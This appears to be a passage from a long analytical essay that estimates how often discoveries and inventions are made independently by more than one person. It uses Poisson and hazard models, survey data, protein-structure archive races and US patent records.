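The estimate of expected finders also varies, from 0.65 to 3 per idea. So even if every entry on the list is genuine, the grades do not settle whether a typical idea had less than one expected finder or several. Whitty doesn't expect mathematics to yield anything as impressive as a Poisson model of discoveries, and mentions that Ken Regan proposed one tongue in cheek. The main problem is with the data, and Whitty seems too pessimistic about the model itself, which at least makes its assumptions explicit.

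A sample that includes singletons can narrow the range somewhat. If λ is the same for every idea, the table implies that about 56% of the ideas found had more than one finder. The model with communication implies 60%, and the model in which λ varies implies 39%. In Potter's sample of about 190 famous inventions, 38% had a parallel success or near-success. This supports the view that ideas differ a lot in how easy they are to find, but only weakly, because Potter's sample covers only inventions between 1800 and 1970, while the 1922 list also includes scientific discoveries and goes back much further. Selecting famous inventions may also have raised his figure. If so, the true share is even lower, and the models with a single λ fit even worse.

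Potter's sample cannot test the figure of 581, because a timeline of inventions lists only things that someone invented. The closest substitute would be a sample of ideas that people could have had decades before anyone did, but historians would first have to agree on when each idea first became possible.

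## From a rediscovery rate to the number of searchers

A sample that includes singletons gives the share of discoveries that had more than one finder. If all ideas have the same λ, this share depends only on λ, so it can be used to estimate the expected number of finders per idea. Estimating the number of searchers requires more information.

### From the share of multiples to λ

Under the Poisson formula, an idea has no finder with probability e^(−λ) and exactly one with probability λe^(−λ). Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share with a single finder is λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)), which simplifies to λ / (e^λ − 1). The rest are multiples, so

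share of multiples = 1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

To get λ from an observed share, one tries values of λ until the formula gives that share. When the share is low, λ is roughly twice the share.

The next table does this for three rates. Clancy reports a rate of 2.9% for protein structures. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, gives 12.7% for serious security flaws in software, and Potter gives 38% for famous inventions. The rates are only illustrations, because they use different time windows and different definitions of what counts as the same discovery.

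| Share of multiples | Expected finders (λ) | Chance that a given finder has company |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.059 | 6% |
| 12.7% | 0.27 | 23% |
| 38% | 0.89 | 59% |

The last column is higher than the first because a multiple has more than one finder. Suppose 127 of 1,000 discoveries are doublets and the rest are singletons. There are then 1,127 finders, and 254 of them, or 23%, share their discovery with someone. Only the later finder in each doublet, or 11% of all finders, would answer yes to a survey question about whether someone else published first. Survey and archive rates are therefore comparable only if they count the same thing.

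Missing records also lower the estimate. When a second finder is missing from the record, a doublet looks like a singleton. If the true share of multiples is 25.4% but half of them are recorded as singletons, the recorded share is 12.7% and the formula gives a λ of 0.27 instead of 0.56. Simonton thought that the historical record had lost many multiples with few finders, so this error could be large.

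### Many weak searchers or a few strong ones

A λ of 0.27 could come from 27 searchers who each have a 1% chance of finding a given idea, or from 2,700 searchers who each have a 0.01% chance. The exact binomial formula gives a share of multiples of 12.5% for the smaller group and 12.9% for the larger one. Telling these apart would take a sample of about 30,000 discoveries, and even then slight variation in the difficulty of the ideas would hide the difference.

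A funder who adds 27 people to the smaller crowd doubles λ, but adding them to the larger crowd raises λ by only 1% if they are no better than its other members.

The most direct way to separate the number of searchers, N, from each one's chance of success, p, is to count everyone who tried, including those who failed, but records of all attempts are rare. If 270 teams had worked on each problem, p would be 0.27/270, or 0.1%.

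One can also measure p by giving the same problem to a known number of people, as Herbert Simon did informally at his lunches. But such a trial overestimates p, because a real searcher also has to choose the problem from many others.

A change in the number of searchers can also help if we know its absolute size. Suppose 10 new people join a field and λ rises from 0.27 to 0.37. If they are as able as the others, each searcher has a 1% chance of making the discovery, so the field had 27 searchers before. Learning only that the field had doubled would not help, since λ would double whether the field began with 27 people or 2,700.

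### When some ideas attract most of the finders

The formula also assumes that every idea has the same λ. Suppose instead that 10% of ideas have a λ of 3 and 90% have a λ of 0.03, for a mean of 0.33. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are easy and 900 are hard. Searchers find 95 of the easy ones, 80 of them more than once, and about 27 of the hard ones, nearly all only once. About 80 of the 122 discoveries, or 66%, are therefore multiples.

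If every idea had the mean λ of 0.33, only 15% of discoveries would be multiples. Someone who saw that 66% were multiples and assumed that every idea had the same λ would estimate it at about 1.9, nearly six times the true mean. They would also conclude that searchers had missed about 15% of the ideas, when the true share was 88%.

The share of multiples can even rise when ideas get harder. If the hard ideas in this example have a λ of 0.003 instead of 0.03, searchers find only about three of them. The easy ideas still produce 80 multiples, but there are fewer singletons, so the share of multiples rises from 66% to 82%. Hard ideas that nobody finds do not appear in the sample, so a high rate may describe only the few ideas that everyone can reach.

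Easy ideas matter most when a researcher has a result and wants to know how many others would find it, because the results researchers have are more often easy ones. The average λ among the 122 discoveries in the example is about 2.4, so an estimate of 1.9 is not far off for them. The same estimate is very wrong for an idea picked from everything that people could have found.

There is some evidence that real ideas are this unequal. Clancy reports that the protein cluster with the most submissions to the field's shared archive gets almost 50 times as many as the median cluster. The grades of multiples provide another check, because unequal ideas produce more triplets for a given number of multiples. Herr and colleagues give the necessary figures for flaws in Chrome, Firefox and Android. The last two columns of the next table show the percentages we would expect if λ were the same for every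 flaw and if it were exponentially distributed across flaws.

| | Flaws with a second finder | Of these, also a third | Same λ for all | Exponential λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 10.8% | about 20% | 7% | 11% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | about 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% | about 30% | 15% | 22% |

In all three products, third finders are more common than either model predicts, most likely because a few flaws are very easy to find and most are hard. But finders may also have influenced one another, and Herr and colleagues warn that their count of flaws with three or more finders may be too high, because it depends on analysts' judgements about which reports describe the same flaw.

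Rediscovery rates are still useful when ideas are unequal, but a single overall rate is a poor summary. If researchers can sort the ideas into groups, for example by how much attention each one was likely to attract, they can estimate λ separately for each group. The sorting has to use information that was available before anyone found the ideas. If historians sort by later fame, the groups may depend on how many people made each discovery.

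### How long a lead lasts

A share of multiples also leaves out how soon the second finder arrives. Suppose that one person finds an idea and keeps it private. The hazard, r, is the rate per year at which someone else finds it. If r is constant, each further day multiplies the chance that the idea is still private by the same factor, so after t years this chance is e^(−rt). The share of such ideas that others have found by then is

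1 − e^(−rt)

The average time until someone else finds the idea, which is the first finder's expected lead, is 1/r. The table gives some examples.

| Found by others in a year | r per year | Expected lead | Found in a month | Found in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 39 years | 0.2% | 40% |
| 5.7% | 0.059 | 17 years | 0.5% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 0.9% | 88% |
| 95% | 3 | 4 months | 22% | nearly 100% |

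*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the source of the 5.7% figure. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about this share of a secret stock of software flaws each year. Someone with a lead of 17 years could delay publishing a find for a year at little risk, but someone with a lead of four months would almost certainly lose priority by waiting that long.

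Like λ, the hazard r is a product. It is the number of searchers multiplied by the rate at which each would find the idea. An r of 3 per year could come from three people who would each find the idea in about a year, or from 300 people who would each need about a century. A short lead therefore shows that the searchers together are close to the idea, but not how many there are.

The 17-year lead is probably too long. Ablon and Bogart calculated what share of the stock had become public in each yearly period and took the median. For 90-day periods, the same method gives 0.87%, which compounds to only about 3.5% a year. For 30-day periods, the median is zero, because in at least half of them nobody disclosed any of the flaws. If the median measured the hazard, its yearly value would not depend so much on the length of the period.

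Their survival analysis measures the hazard more directly. It follows 127 exploits (programs that use the flaws) from the date somebody first found the underlying flaw, and it allows for those still secret when the study ended. The average life is 6.9 years, which means others find about 13.5% in a year. The two analyses use different subsets of the data, so they need not agree exactly, but a lead of about seven years seems the better estimate for this collection.

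The same data support a constant hazard reasonably well. With a constant hazard and a mean lifetime of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits should last less than 2.0 years, half less than 4.8 years and three quarters less than 9.6 years. The survival curve, which doesn't assume a constant hazard, gives 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years.

The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could know the 5.7% figure without access to every flaw that every party had found. This is correct if rediscoveries that the second finder keeps secret also count. The RAND data include only discoveries that became public, so they may miss much of the hazard, and the true lead could be well under seven years.

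### The window before publication

In most fields, publication soon ends the search, so duplicates can occur only in the short window between the first find and its publication. If that window lasts w years, the share of finds with a duplicate is 1 − e^(−rw).

The expected lead depends heavily on the length of the window. If 5% of finds in a field have a duplicate and the window is three months, r is about 0.2 and the expected lead is five years. If the window is two years, the expected lead is 39 years. Two fields with the same duplicate rate could therefore have expected leads that differ eightfold.

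The window also affects how to interpret the earlier formula. There, λ is the expected number of finders over a whole search period, which begins before anyone has found the idea. In software records, the window starts only when the first person reports a flaw. With that starting point, 12.7% corresponds to an rw of 0.14, the expected number of further finders before the window closes. This is about half of the 0.27 given earlier because, on average, about half of the search period has passed when the first finder succeeds.

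Extending a rediscovery rate beyond the period in which it was measured can mislead, as records from Chrome show. Herr and colleagues found that about 6.9% of the flaws had a second report within a month and 10.2% within a year. If reports had continued at the first month's pace, 58% would have had one within a year. The shortfall is partly because people have little reason to report a flaw once the company has published a fix. Fixes come at different times for different flaws, so even the first month's rate may be too low.

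The rest of the shortfall may arise because some flaws are easier to find than others. If half of all ideas have an r of 3 and half an r of 0.03, others will find 49% of them in the first year, 7% of the remainder in the second and 3% of what is left in the third. The rate falls because the easy ideas tend to be found first, so a falling rate of rediscovery is compatible with a constant hazard for each idea.

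### If the first finder gives up

Clancy uses a constant hazard to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. He assumes that a project takes a year and that there is a 2 to 3% chance that someone else will publish the idea first in that time. If that yearly chance stays the same after the researcher drops the idea, the probability that nobody has published it 20 years later is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54 to 67%.

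The result depends on how long projects take. If the 2 to 3% chance covers a two-year project, the annual chance is about half that, and 74 to 82% of the ideas would remain unfound after 20 years. But Clancy suggests that important ideas attract many more searchers. If each had a 10% chance of being found each year, only 12% would remain unfound after 20 years.

He names two weak points himself: the chance that an idea is found in a given year may change over time, and ideas are not all alike. As knowledge builds up around a gap, the missing idea may become easier to see, but the field may also move on and stop working near it. If the chance stays at 2.5% a year, 60% of ideas remain unfound after 20 years. If it starts at 2.5% and grows by a tenth each year, 23% remain unfound, and if it shrinks by a tenth each year, 80% do. We cannot tell which of these is right from data on who gets anticipated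 within a year or two.

When some ideas are more likely to be found than others, the number that stay unfound is usually higher than if all had the average chance. Suppose that 10% of dropped ideas have a 16% chance of being found each year and the other 90% have a 1% chance. The average is still 2.5%, but 74% of the ideas remain unfound after 20 years, compared with 60% if every idea had a 2.5% chance. Nearly all of the unfound ideas are in the larger group, because other researchers would find only 18% of that group but 97% of the smaller one.

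Clancy's calculation therefore gives different answers for different ideas. Whether someone would have replaced Einstein depends on the hazard for relativity in 1905, and an average over ordinary papers is a poor guide to that hazard.

The 2 to 3% may also be too low because it counts only rivals who finished. A dropped idea would also be open to people who would have started on it later or who gave up when they heard someone else was ahead. How much this adds depends on how many searchers were put off, which is Merton's question about forestalled multiples. The extrapolation is most useful as a warning that low rates of simultaneous discovery are hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would quickly make every lost discovery.

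### Estimating the pool from the overlap

The overlap between what two searchers find in the same area can also be used to estimate how many ideas are there. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one search finds n1 ideas, a second search finds n2, and m ideas are in both sets. If the searches are independent and all ideas are equally easy to find, the second search should find the same share of the first searcher's ideas as it does of the whole pool. So m/n1 is about equal to n2/pool, which gives

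pool = n1 × n2 / m

If two searches each find 100 ideas and 10 are in both sets, the estimated pool is 100 × 100 / 10, or 1,000 ideas. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. Chance could easily make the overlap 7 or 13, and the estimate would then be about 1,430 or 770. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero, and one can say only that the pool is probably large.

When searchers have read the same sources, the formula underestimates the pool of ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, and both searchers have read a review article that points towards 100 of them. Each searcher finds 50 ideas from those 100 and 50 from the remaining 900. On average, they share 25 ideas from the first group (50 × 50 / 100) and about 3 from the second (50 × 50 / 900). With an overlap of 28, the formula gives a pool of about 360 ideas, roughly a third of the true number.

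There are still only two searchers, and neither copied from the other. But someone who saw that 28% of each person's finds were duplicates, instead of the expected 10%, might conclude that the field was crowded or nearly exhausted. Ideas that are easy for everybody increase duplication just as a shared review article does, because both searchers find them first.

Software offers realistic examples of common exposure. Ablon and Bogart point out that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues add that people watch where successful researchers are looking. Anyone who followed Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich's work in 2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to search, so later discoveries there would not have been strictly independent.

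Searchers who avoid each other cause the opposite error. For example, the pool of 1,000 ideas might have two equal halves, with one searcher finding 80 ideas in the first half and 20 in the second, and the other doing the reverse. They will have only about 6 ideas in common, so the formula gives a pool of about 1,560. Rivals who deliberately choose different approaches can therefore make a field seem to have fewer searchers and more ideas than it has.

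Capture and recapture can also estimate the number of searchers, by comparing lists of finders' names instead of lists of ideas. For example, with λ = 0.27 as before, 1,000 ideas can be split into two batches of 500. With 27 searchers who each have a 1% chance per idea, nearly all 27 names will appear in both batches. With 2,700 searchers who each have a 0.01% chance, each batch will have about 132 names, and an average of about 6.4 will appear in both. Multiplying 132 by 132 and dividing by 6.4 gives about 2,700 searchers, most of whom have found nothing. The share of multiples is almost the same in the two cases, but the overlap in names makes them easy to distinguish.

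This works only if the same people search for both batches of ideas, and it is sensitive to differences in ability. Suppose that 10% of the 2,700 searchers are ten times as likely to succeed as the others. The abler searchers will appear in both lists more often, and the estimate falls to about 980. That undercounts the people, but it is close to the number of equally able searchers who would produce the same overlap. Given Merton's point about genius, the number of equally able searchers may be more useful for judging how easily the field could replace one of its members.

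## Surveys of scientists and records of unpublished research

Published papers leave out many of the people who nearly made a discovery. Researchers can find some of them by asking scientists in surveys whether anyone has beaten them to a result. In protein research, an archive also records finished work before publication.

### Hagstrom's survey of 1966

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966 and published the results in 1974. He asked whether anyone had ever *anticipated* them, meaning published their result first, which scientists now usually call getting scooped. Clancy reports that 63% said this had happened at least once in their career, and 16% said more than once. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were about being anticipated in their current research, and 1.2% said it had already happened.

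Clancy converts the 1.2% into a rate per project. Survey respondents are at every stage of their work, so he assumes they are halfway through on average. If the risk is constant over a project, they have faced half the total risk, so the risk for the whole project is about twice 1.2%, or roughly 2.5%.

This estimate may be too low. A scientist who abandoned a project because a rival published first would have answered about the next project, so the loss would not count. The risk of being beaten may also be greater near the end of a project, when rivals who started at about the same time are finishing too. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result, and some may have included partial overlaps.

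The career figures provide a rough check. If the chance of losing a project is 2.5%, a scientist needs about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one. If the average respondent had completed only 20, the chance per project would have to be about 5% for the same 63%.

Hagstrom's career figures don't fit a constant risk very well. If 63% of scientists had been beaten to a discovery at least once and all ran the same risk, about 26% should have been beaten more than once, but Hagstrom found only 16%. Differences in how much they published, or in how popular their topics were, would make the expected figure even higher. Perhaps scientists forget the less painful cases, or move to problems that fewer people work on after being beaten once.

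### A near-census of protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used dated records instead of memories. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and recording how they scatter X-rays. Two teams working on the same protein are asking the same question, which has one right answer, so the study avoids most of the disputes found in the historical lists over whether two discoveries were the same.

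Nearly all journals require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of more than 150,000 structures, before publication. Teams usually do this at about the time they submit their paper. The deposit stays confidential until the paper is published, typically two to six months later. Even the journal's reviewers see only a receipt. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. A team that deposits a structure and then gives up on publishing it is therefore on record, and its rivals can't have copied the structure from the archive while it was confidential.

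Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if the archive's software puts them in a cluster of proteins whose amino acid sequences are at least 50% similar. They count a race when a second team deposits its structure before the archive releases the first team's. The winner is the team whose structure the archive releases first.

In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, solved the structure of the same enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012 and Irvine in September, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure came out in June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's in August with a paper in a more specialised journal. The Leiden team wrote that the two proteins were positioned in essentially the same way in both structures.

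In archive records from 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. The 1,668 projects that lost were about 2.5% of the total. Clancy's estimate from Hagstrom's survey is the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because the survey estimate covers a whole project while the archive figure covers only the few months between finishing the work and publishing it.

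### Which structures to count

The rate also depends on which structures are in the denominator. Clancy's figure of 2.9% for proteins with independent discovery comes from a 2020 version of the study. Many deposits in the archive are of proteins whose structure was already known, so they could not have been first.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein 2025), a companion study, also examined a sample limited to the first structure of each protein. About 7% of these structures were in a race, compared with 3% of all structures solved with X-rays. The 7% is the better estimate of how often a new discovery has a second finder, although this sample leaves out papers that report several structures.

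The choice between 7% and 2.9% makes a large difference to the hazard. If the window between deposit and release averages four months, 7% implies a hazard of about 0.22 per year and an expected lead of about four and a half years. At 2.9%, the expected lead would be about 11 years.

Even the 7% leaves out teams that were still working when a rival published. University and company labs take an average of 1.7 years to go from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure. If rivals would have kept finishing at a rate of 0.22 per year, another team already had data for about 31% of new proteins when the winner's structure came out. The true share is probably lower, because races are likely to be concentrated on popular proteins. Still, the estimate suggests that Merton's forestalled multiples could easily outnumber the visible ones.

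Some of these teams carry on and can be identified from the archive's dates, but teams that give up before depositing anything leave no record. Hill and Stein report that the teams that carry on take 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already finished when they lost. They tend to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their work looks like a follow-up, although it began independently.

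Hill and Stein also left out some real duplicates. They needed a clear winner, so they dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart and pairs that a journal published together. Those are among the best cases for measuring how often discoveries coincide. However, counting proteins that are only 50% similar as the same raises the number of duplicates.

Crystallographers may also have avoided each other's proteins. When the field was small, an honour system discouraged them from starting on a protein that another group was known to be studying, but the system broke down as the field grew. Where people still followed it, it would partly explain a low rate of races.

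### Fear of losing and the cost of losing

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the risk of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average estimate was 27%, while the risk calculated from the archive is about 3%. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply, but that alone probably doesn't explain a ninefold difference. This gap weakens Merton's argument that scientists' hurry and secrecy show how many rivals they have.

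They also overestimated the citation penalty for losing. They expected the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning one, but the actual difference was 21%. Most of this gap arose because losing papers appeared in less prominent journals. Among pairs of published papers, it was only about 4% after Hill and Stein allowed for the journal. Losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all than winners, who published 88% of the time. In this field, then, most duplicates that reach the deposit stage are published.

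How rival labs share credit depends on which one wins. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A historian who looks for rivals among much-cited papers will therefore tend to overlook obscure labs, including some that were first.

These races are also a better test than Simonton's of whether eminent discoverers tend to come first, because Hill and Stein measured each team's standing from its record before the race. The outcome was close to random, except that winners had slightly better records, enough to predict about 6% more citations, and 28% of them came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22% of losers.

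This favours chance over genius, but only among teams that finished within months of each other, because a scientist able enough to finish five years ahead of everyone else would not have been in a race.

### Important proteins attract more teams

Papers on proteins in races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. This suggests that more teams work on important problems, but because citations come after the discovery, a race might itself draw attention to a protein.

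To avoid this problem, Hill and Stein used a companion study to predict each paper's citations from facts available before the structure was solved, including the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. Less than 6% of the proteins ranked lowest by predicted citations were in races, compared with more than 10% of those ranked highest. If the window before publication was equally long for both groups, the hazard was at least 1.7 times as high for the highest-ranked proteins.

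The real effect of expected importance is probably larger, because the predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations, and scientists in the field have much information that the model lacks. The Covid-19 pandemic is an extreme example of a problem whose importance everyone could see. INSEAD Knowledge reported in 2020 that more than 150 teams were looking for a vaccine. Historical lists almost never provide such a direct count of searchers.

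Hill and Stein explain the pattern with a model in which two scientists each decide how much to invest in starting a project. A more valuable project justifies a larger investment, which makes each of them more likely to get started and so makes a race more likely. A likely rival makes the project less attractive, because either scientist may come second. In Stein (2021), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, the expected credit of a scientist who starts is

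expected credit = W − ½ × g × (W − L)

Here W is the credit for winning, L is the credit for losing, and g is the chance that the rival also starts. The ½ is there because the two are equally likely to win.

If W is 1 and the loser gets 21% less, a rival who is certain to exist reduces the expected credit only to 0.895. With the 59% penalty that scientists expected, it falls to 0.705. Neither reduction is large compared with the difference in value between a routine protein and one that could lead to a drug. A scientist who wants citations may therefore do better to choose an important problem that a rival is also working on than a dull one with no rival.

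A survey experiment supports the first step in this explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how important a hypothetical project seemed, and researchers in several fields expected more competition for projects that seemed more important. In the archive, teams also completed high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, but at lower quality. However, this shows only that the teams believed they had rivals, and scientists in this field greatly overestimate the risk of competition.

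Publicly funded structural genomics groups aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins, including ones that few others study. An average of 2.2 earlier papers had discussed each of their proteins, compared with 6.7 for the proteins that other labs chose. Only 3% of their new structures were in races, compared with 8% for other labs. So people with much the same techniques can have quite different rates of duplication because they choose different problems. Part of the gap may also arise because these groups try to make their results public quickly and often don't write a paper, which leaves less time for a rival to deposit the same structure.

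The archive also roughly indicates how many researchers are working on the same problem. Stein found that clusters of high-potential proteins had about 30% more deposits. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, interprets this as a sign that several teams were working on these proteins at once.

Deposit counts can overstate how many teams were competing, because one lab can deposit several versions of a protein and others can return to it years after the first structure came out. Clusters contain six deposits on average, and only some of those could have been in a race. The published study measures competition by whether a race took place, which better indicates that teams were close to the same result at the same time. Clancy reports an almost 50-fold gap between the busiest cluster and the median one, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of importance because it doesn't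 compare important proteins with unimportant ones.

The races suggest less extreme crowding, since only 5.6% of them had three or more teams. If 7% of new proteins have more than one finder and all proteins are equally easy to find, we would expect about 4.7% of races to have three or more. If the expected number of finders followed an exponential distribution across proteins, we would expect 7%. So proteins probably differ in how many teams are about to solve them, but a few extremely crowded ones can't account for most of the races.

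### Duplicates in the published literature

Few other fields have an archive like this, so researchers have looked for signs of duplication in the text and citations of published papers. Clancy describes a study by Painter and colleagues (2020) of new technical words in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They listed the technical words used in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then identified 3,488 new ones from 2007 to 2011 that appeared again in at least one later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

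This overstates independent discovery in several ways. If one author used a new word in two papers that year, it would count as a duplicate. A word in a December paper could have come from a paper published in January. Many of the words were also already in use in other fields, so two authors might have picked one up from the same source. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is plausible after allowing for repeated authors.

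The method also misses a great deal, because two people can describe the same idea in different words and many ideas need no new word. For example, a new proof or a better measurement of a known quantity may use only familiar terms. Painter and colleagues went on to study only five keywords that different people had introduced at the same time and that appeared in every later year.

Bikard found his 10,927 pairs of papers by looking for papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. Many of the pairs appeared at nearly the same time, often next to each other in one issue of a journal, so his method includes the near-ties that Hill and Stein dropped.

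We can't calculate a rate of simultaneous discovery from Bikard's pairs of papers without knowing how many papers were eligible for inclusion. Each paper needed at least five citations, and the full text of at least three papers citing both had to be available. PubMed, the biomedical index that Bikard searched, lists 29.3 million papers. Dividing the number of pairs by that total gives about 0.04%, but most of those papers may not have been eligible. If 5% were eligible, the rate would be 0.7%, and if 1% were, it would be 3.7%. Clancy favours a figure well below 3%, but this depends on the share of papers that were eligible, which nobody has measured.

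Bikard's method can't detect a duplicate if one team got nearly all the credit or if the losing team never published. Hill and Stein can find both kinds, but only for protein structures. Bikard's method could also include pairs of papers that people cite together for another reason, such as two complementary halves of one finding. His similarity measures help remove these pairs, but they also remove some real duplicates written in different terms.

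### Why the rate is higher for famous inventions

The rates in these studies are far below the 38% of famous inventions for which Potter found a parallel success or near-success. But the studies allowed very different amounts of time for a duplicate to appear.

| Evidence | Share with a duplicate | Time in which one could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey, current projects | about 2.5% | the length of the project |
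| New protein structures | 7% | usually two to six months |
| New words in evolutionary medicine | at most 5.6% | one calendar year |
| Famous inventions | 38% | no limit |

The difference in time periods alone could explain much of the gap between a rate of 7% over a few months and one of 38% with no time limit. At a constant hazard of 0.22 per year, a second team would find 35% of new protein structures within two years if the first team kept its result secret. That estimate is probably too high, because teams would find the popular proteins early and the rate would then fall.

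Another part of the difference comes from importance that people can see in advance. If the time allowed were the same, raising the rate from 7% to 38% would take about six times as many expected finders per idea. The 1.7-fold difference between high- and low-potential proteins is much smaller, but proteins are more alike than inventions are. A better electric light had obvious value to a great many people, while most patents and papers interest only a few specialists. Hagstrom's survey also fits this explanation, since scientists whose work received more citations were more likely to have been anticipated, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written.

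Selecting discoveries by their later fame raises the rate of multiples further. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 discoveries look important in advance, and that 20% of these have a second finder, compared with 2% of the other 900. Overall, 3.8% are multiples. If half of the important-looking discoveries and 1% of the others become famous, about 17% of the famous ones are multiples. If having two finders also makes a discovery 1.5 times as likely to become famous, the share rises to about 24%.

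Clancy concludes from this that the discoveries most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them. Potter's sample is weak evidence against that view.

The protein archive could help settle the question. Some proteins that were predicted to receive few citations turned out to be very important. If Clancy is right, they should have been in races about as rarely as other proteins with low predictions. If they were in races much more often, either scientists recognised their importance in ways the predictions didn't capture, or the races helped make them well known.

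## Patent records and periods when communication was cut

Patent examiners compare each new application with earlier ones, so their files can reveal duplicates among ordinary inventions as well as famous ones. Some of these files also show how much information the rival inventors shared.

### Contests between rival inventors

Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, while most other countries gave it to whoever filed first. If two unrelated parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decided between them in a procedure called a *patent interference*. Three judges used evidence such as dated laboratory notebooks and testimony from colleagues to determine who first had the idea and who first put it into workable form. The rival claims to the telephone led to an interference.

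Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Judges ruled on who was first in about 20% of the cases, and one side conceded in about 59%, often as part of a settlement. Only 3.5% ended with a finding that the inventions did not overlap. The dispute between the Broad Institute and the University of California over the gene-editing technique CRISPR also ended this way in 2017, when the judges ruled that the two had claimed separate inventions.

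These records partly answer Schmookler's doubt that supposed multiples were the same discovery. On average, more than three-quarters of the claims in a party's application were in dispute. The rules excluded rivals with a common owner, and the judges found in only one of the 1,329 cases that one party had taken the whole invention from the other.

Clancy compares the 1,329 decisions with about 6.3 million patent applications from 1996 to 2012, a rate of about 0.02%. This is far too low to be the rate at which inventors duplicate each other's work. To qualify, two applications usually had to arrive within three months of each other, a rule meant to exclude people who had copied a published application. A rate of 0.02% in three months is a hazard of about 0.0008 per year, which would give an inventor who kept an invention secret an expected lead of more than 1,000 years.

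Most duplicates probably never reached a decision, because an examiner had to notice the overlap during a routine search and the claims had to be patentable in every other respect. Some inventors would have narrowed their claims or withdrawn once they learned of a rival, and others would never have filed. Inventors who waited too long could also lose their claim to priority. Lutzker had a working canapé maker by early 1976 but did not file until late 1980. Plet had hers working by early 1980, filed that March, and won the patent.

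The number of parties per case also suggests that many duplicates are missing. Three parties took part in 24 cases and two parties in 1,301. Under the Poisson formula, this ratio gives a λ of 3 × 24/1,301, or about 0.055, which implies that about 2.7% of inventions have more than one finder, over 100 times the recorded rate. The estimate is rough, because an examiner had more chances to notice an overlap among three applications than between two, and a few crowded technologies could account for most of the three-party cases.

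### Rejections for lack of novelty

Examiners also reject applications for inventions that an earlier patent already covers. *Patents Used in Patent Office Rejections as Indicators of Value* (Cotropia and Schwartz, 2025) uses these rejections to estimate the earlier patent's value. Clancy, citing the 2018 version of the study, reports that examiners had used slightly more than 200,000 of the 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 (about 14%) to reject a later application for lack of novelty. The rejections come from roughly the decade after 2008.

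Many of these rejections do not involve a full duplicate, because an application usually makes several claims and an earlier patent may cover only one. Applicants also have reason to start with broad claims and narrow them when an examiner objects. To allow for this, Clancy uses Frakes and Wasserman (2014), who followed 1.4 million applications filed after March 2001. Examiners rejected 56% of them for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% never became patents. If all those failures were due to lack of novelty, then 57% (32/56) of the applications with a novelty rejection failed because of it. Taking 57% of 14% gives 8%, Clancy's upper bound on the share of patented inventions that someone reinvents within a decade.

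He puts little weight on this figure, and several of the steps are weak. Applications also fail because the invention is obvious or badly described, so 57% is too high. But 8% isn't an upper limit, because examiners can use one patent against several applications. If they used it against two, and each rejection had a 57% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one was fatal would be 82%.

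The rejected applicants may also have copied the earlier invention without changing it enough, rather than discovering it independently. On the other hand, the count omits inventors who found the earlier patent and stopped work. It also starts only in 2008, when a patent issued in 1999 had already been public for nine years, so it misses any duplicates that examiners rejected in those years.

The two patent measures differ by a factor of about 400, even after Clancy's adjustment.

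| | Interference decisions | Novelty rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inventions | about 0.02% | about 14%, or 8% after adjustment |
| Time in which a duplicate could appear | usually three months | about ten years |
| What has to match | the same patentable invention | at least one claim |
| Copying | largely excluded | included |
| When it counts | after a formal contest | when an examiner objects |

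The difference in time span could account for a factor of 40, since a decade contains 40 three-month periods. Spread evenly, 8% per decade is 0.2% per three months, which is still ten times the interference rate. Looser matching, copying and the many disputes that never reached the judges could easily explain the remaining tenfold difference. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate, but the novelty rejections at least show that overlap is much more common than the interference record suggests.

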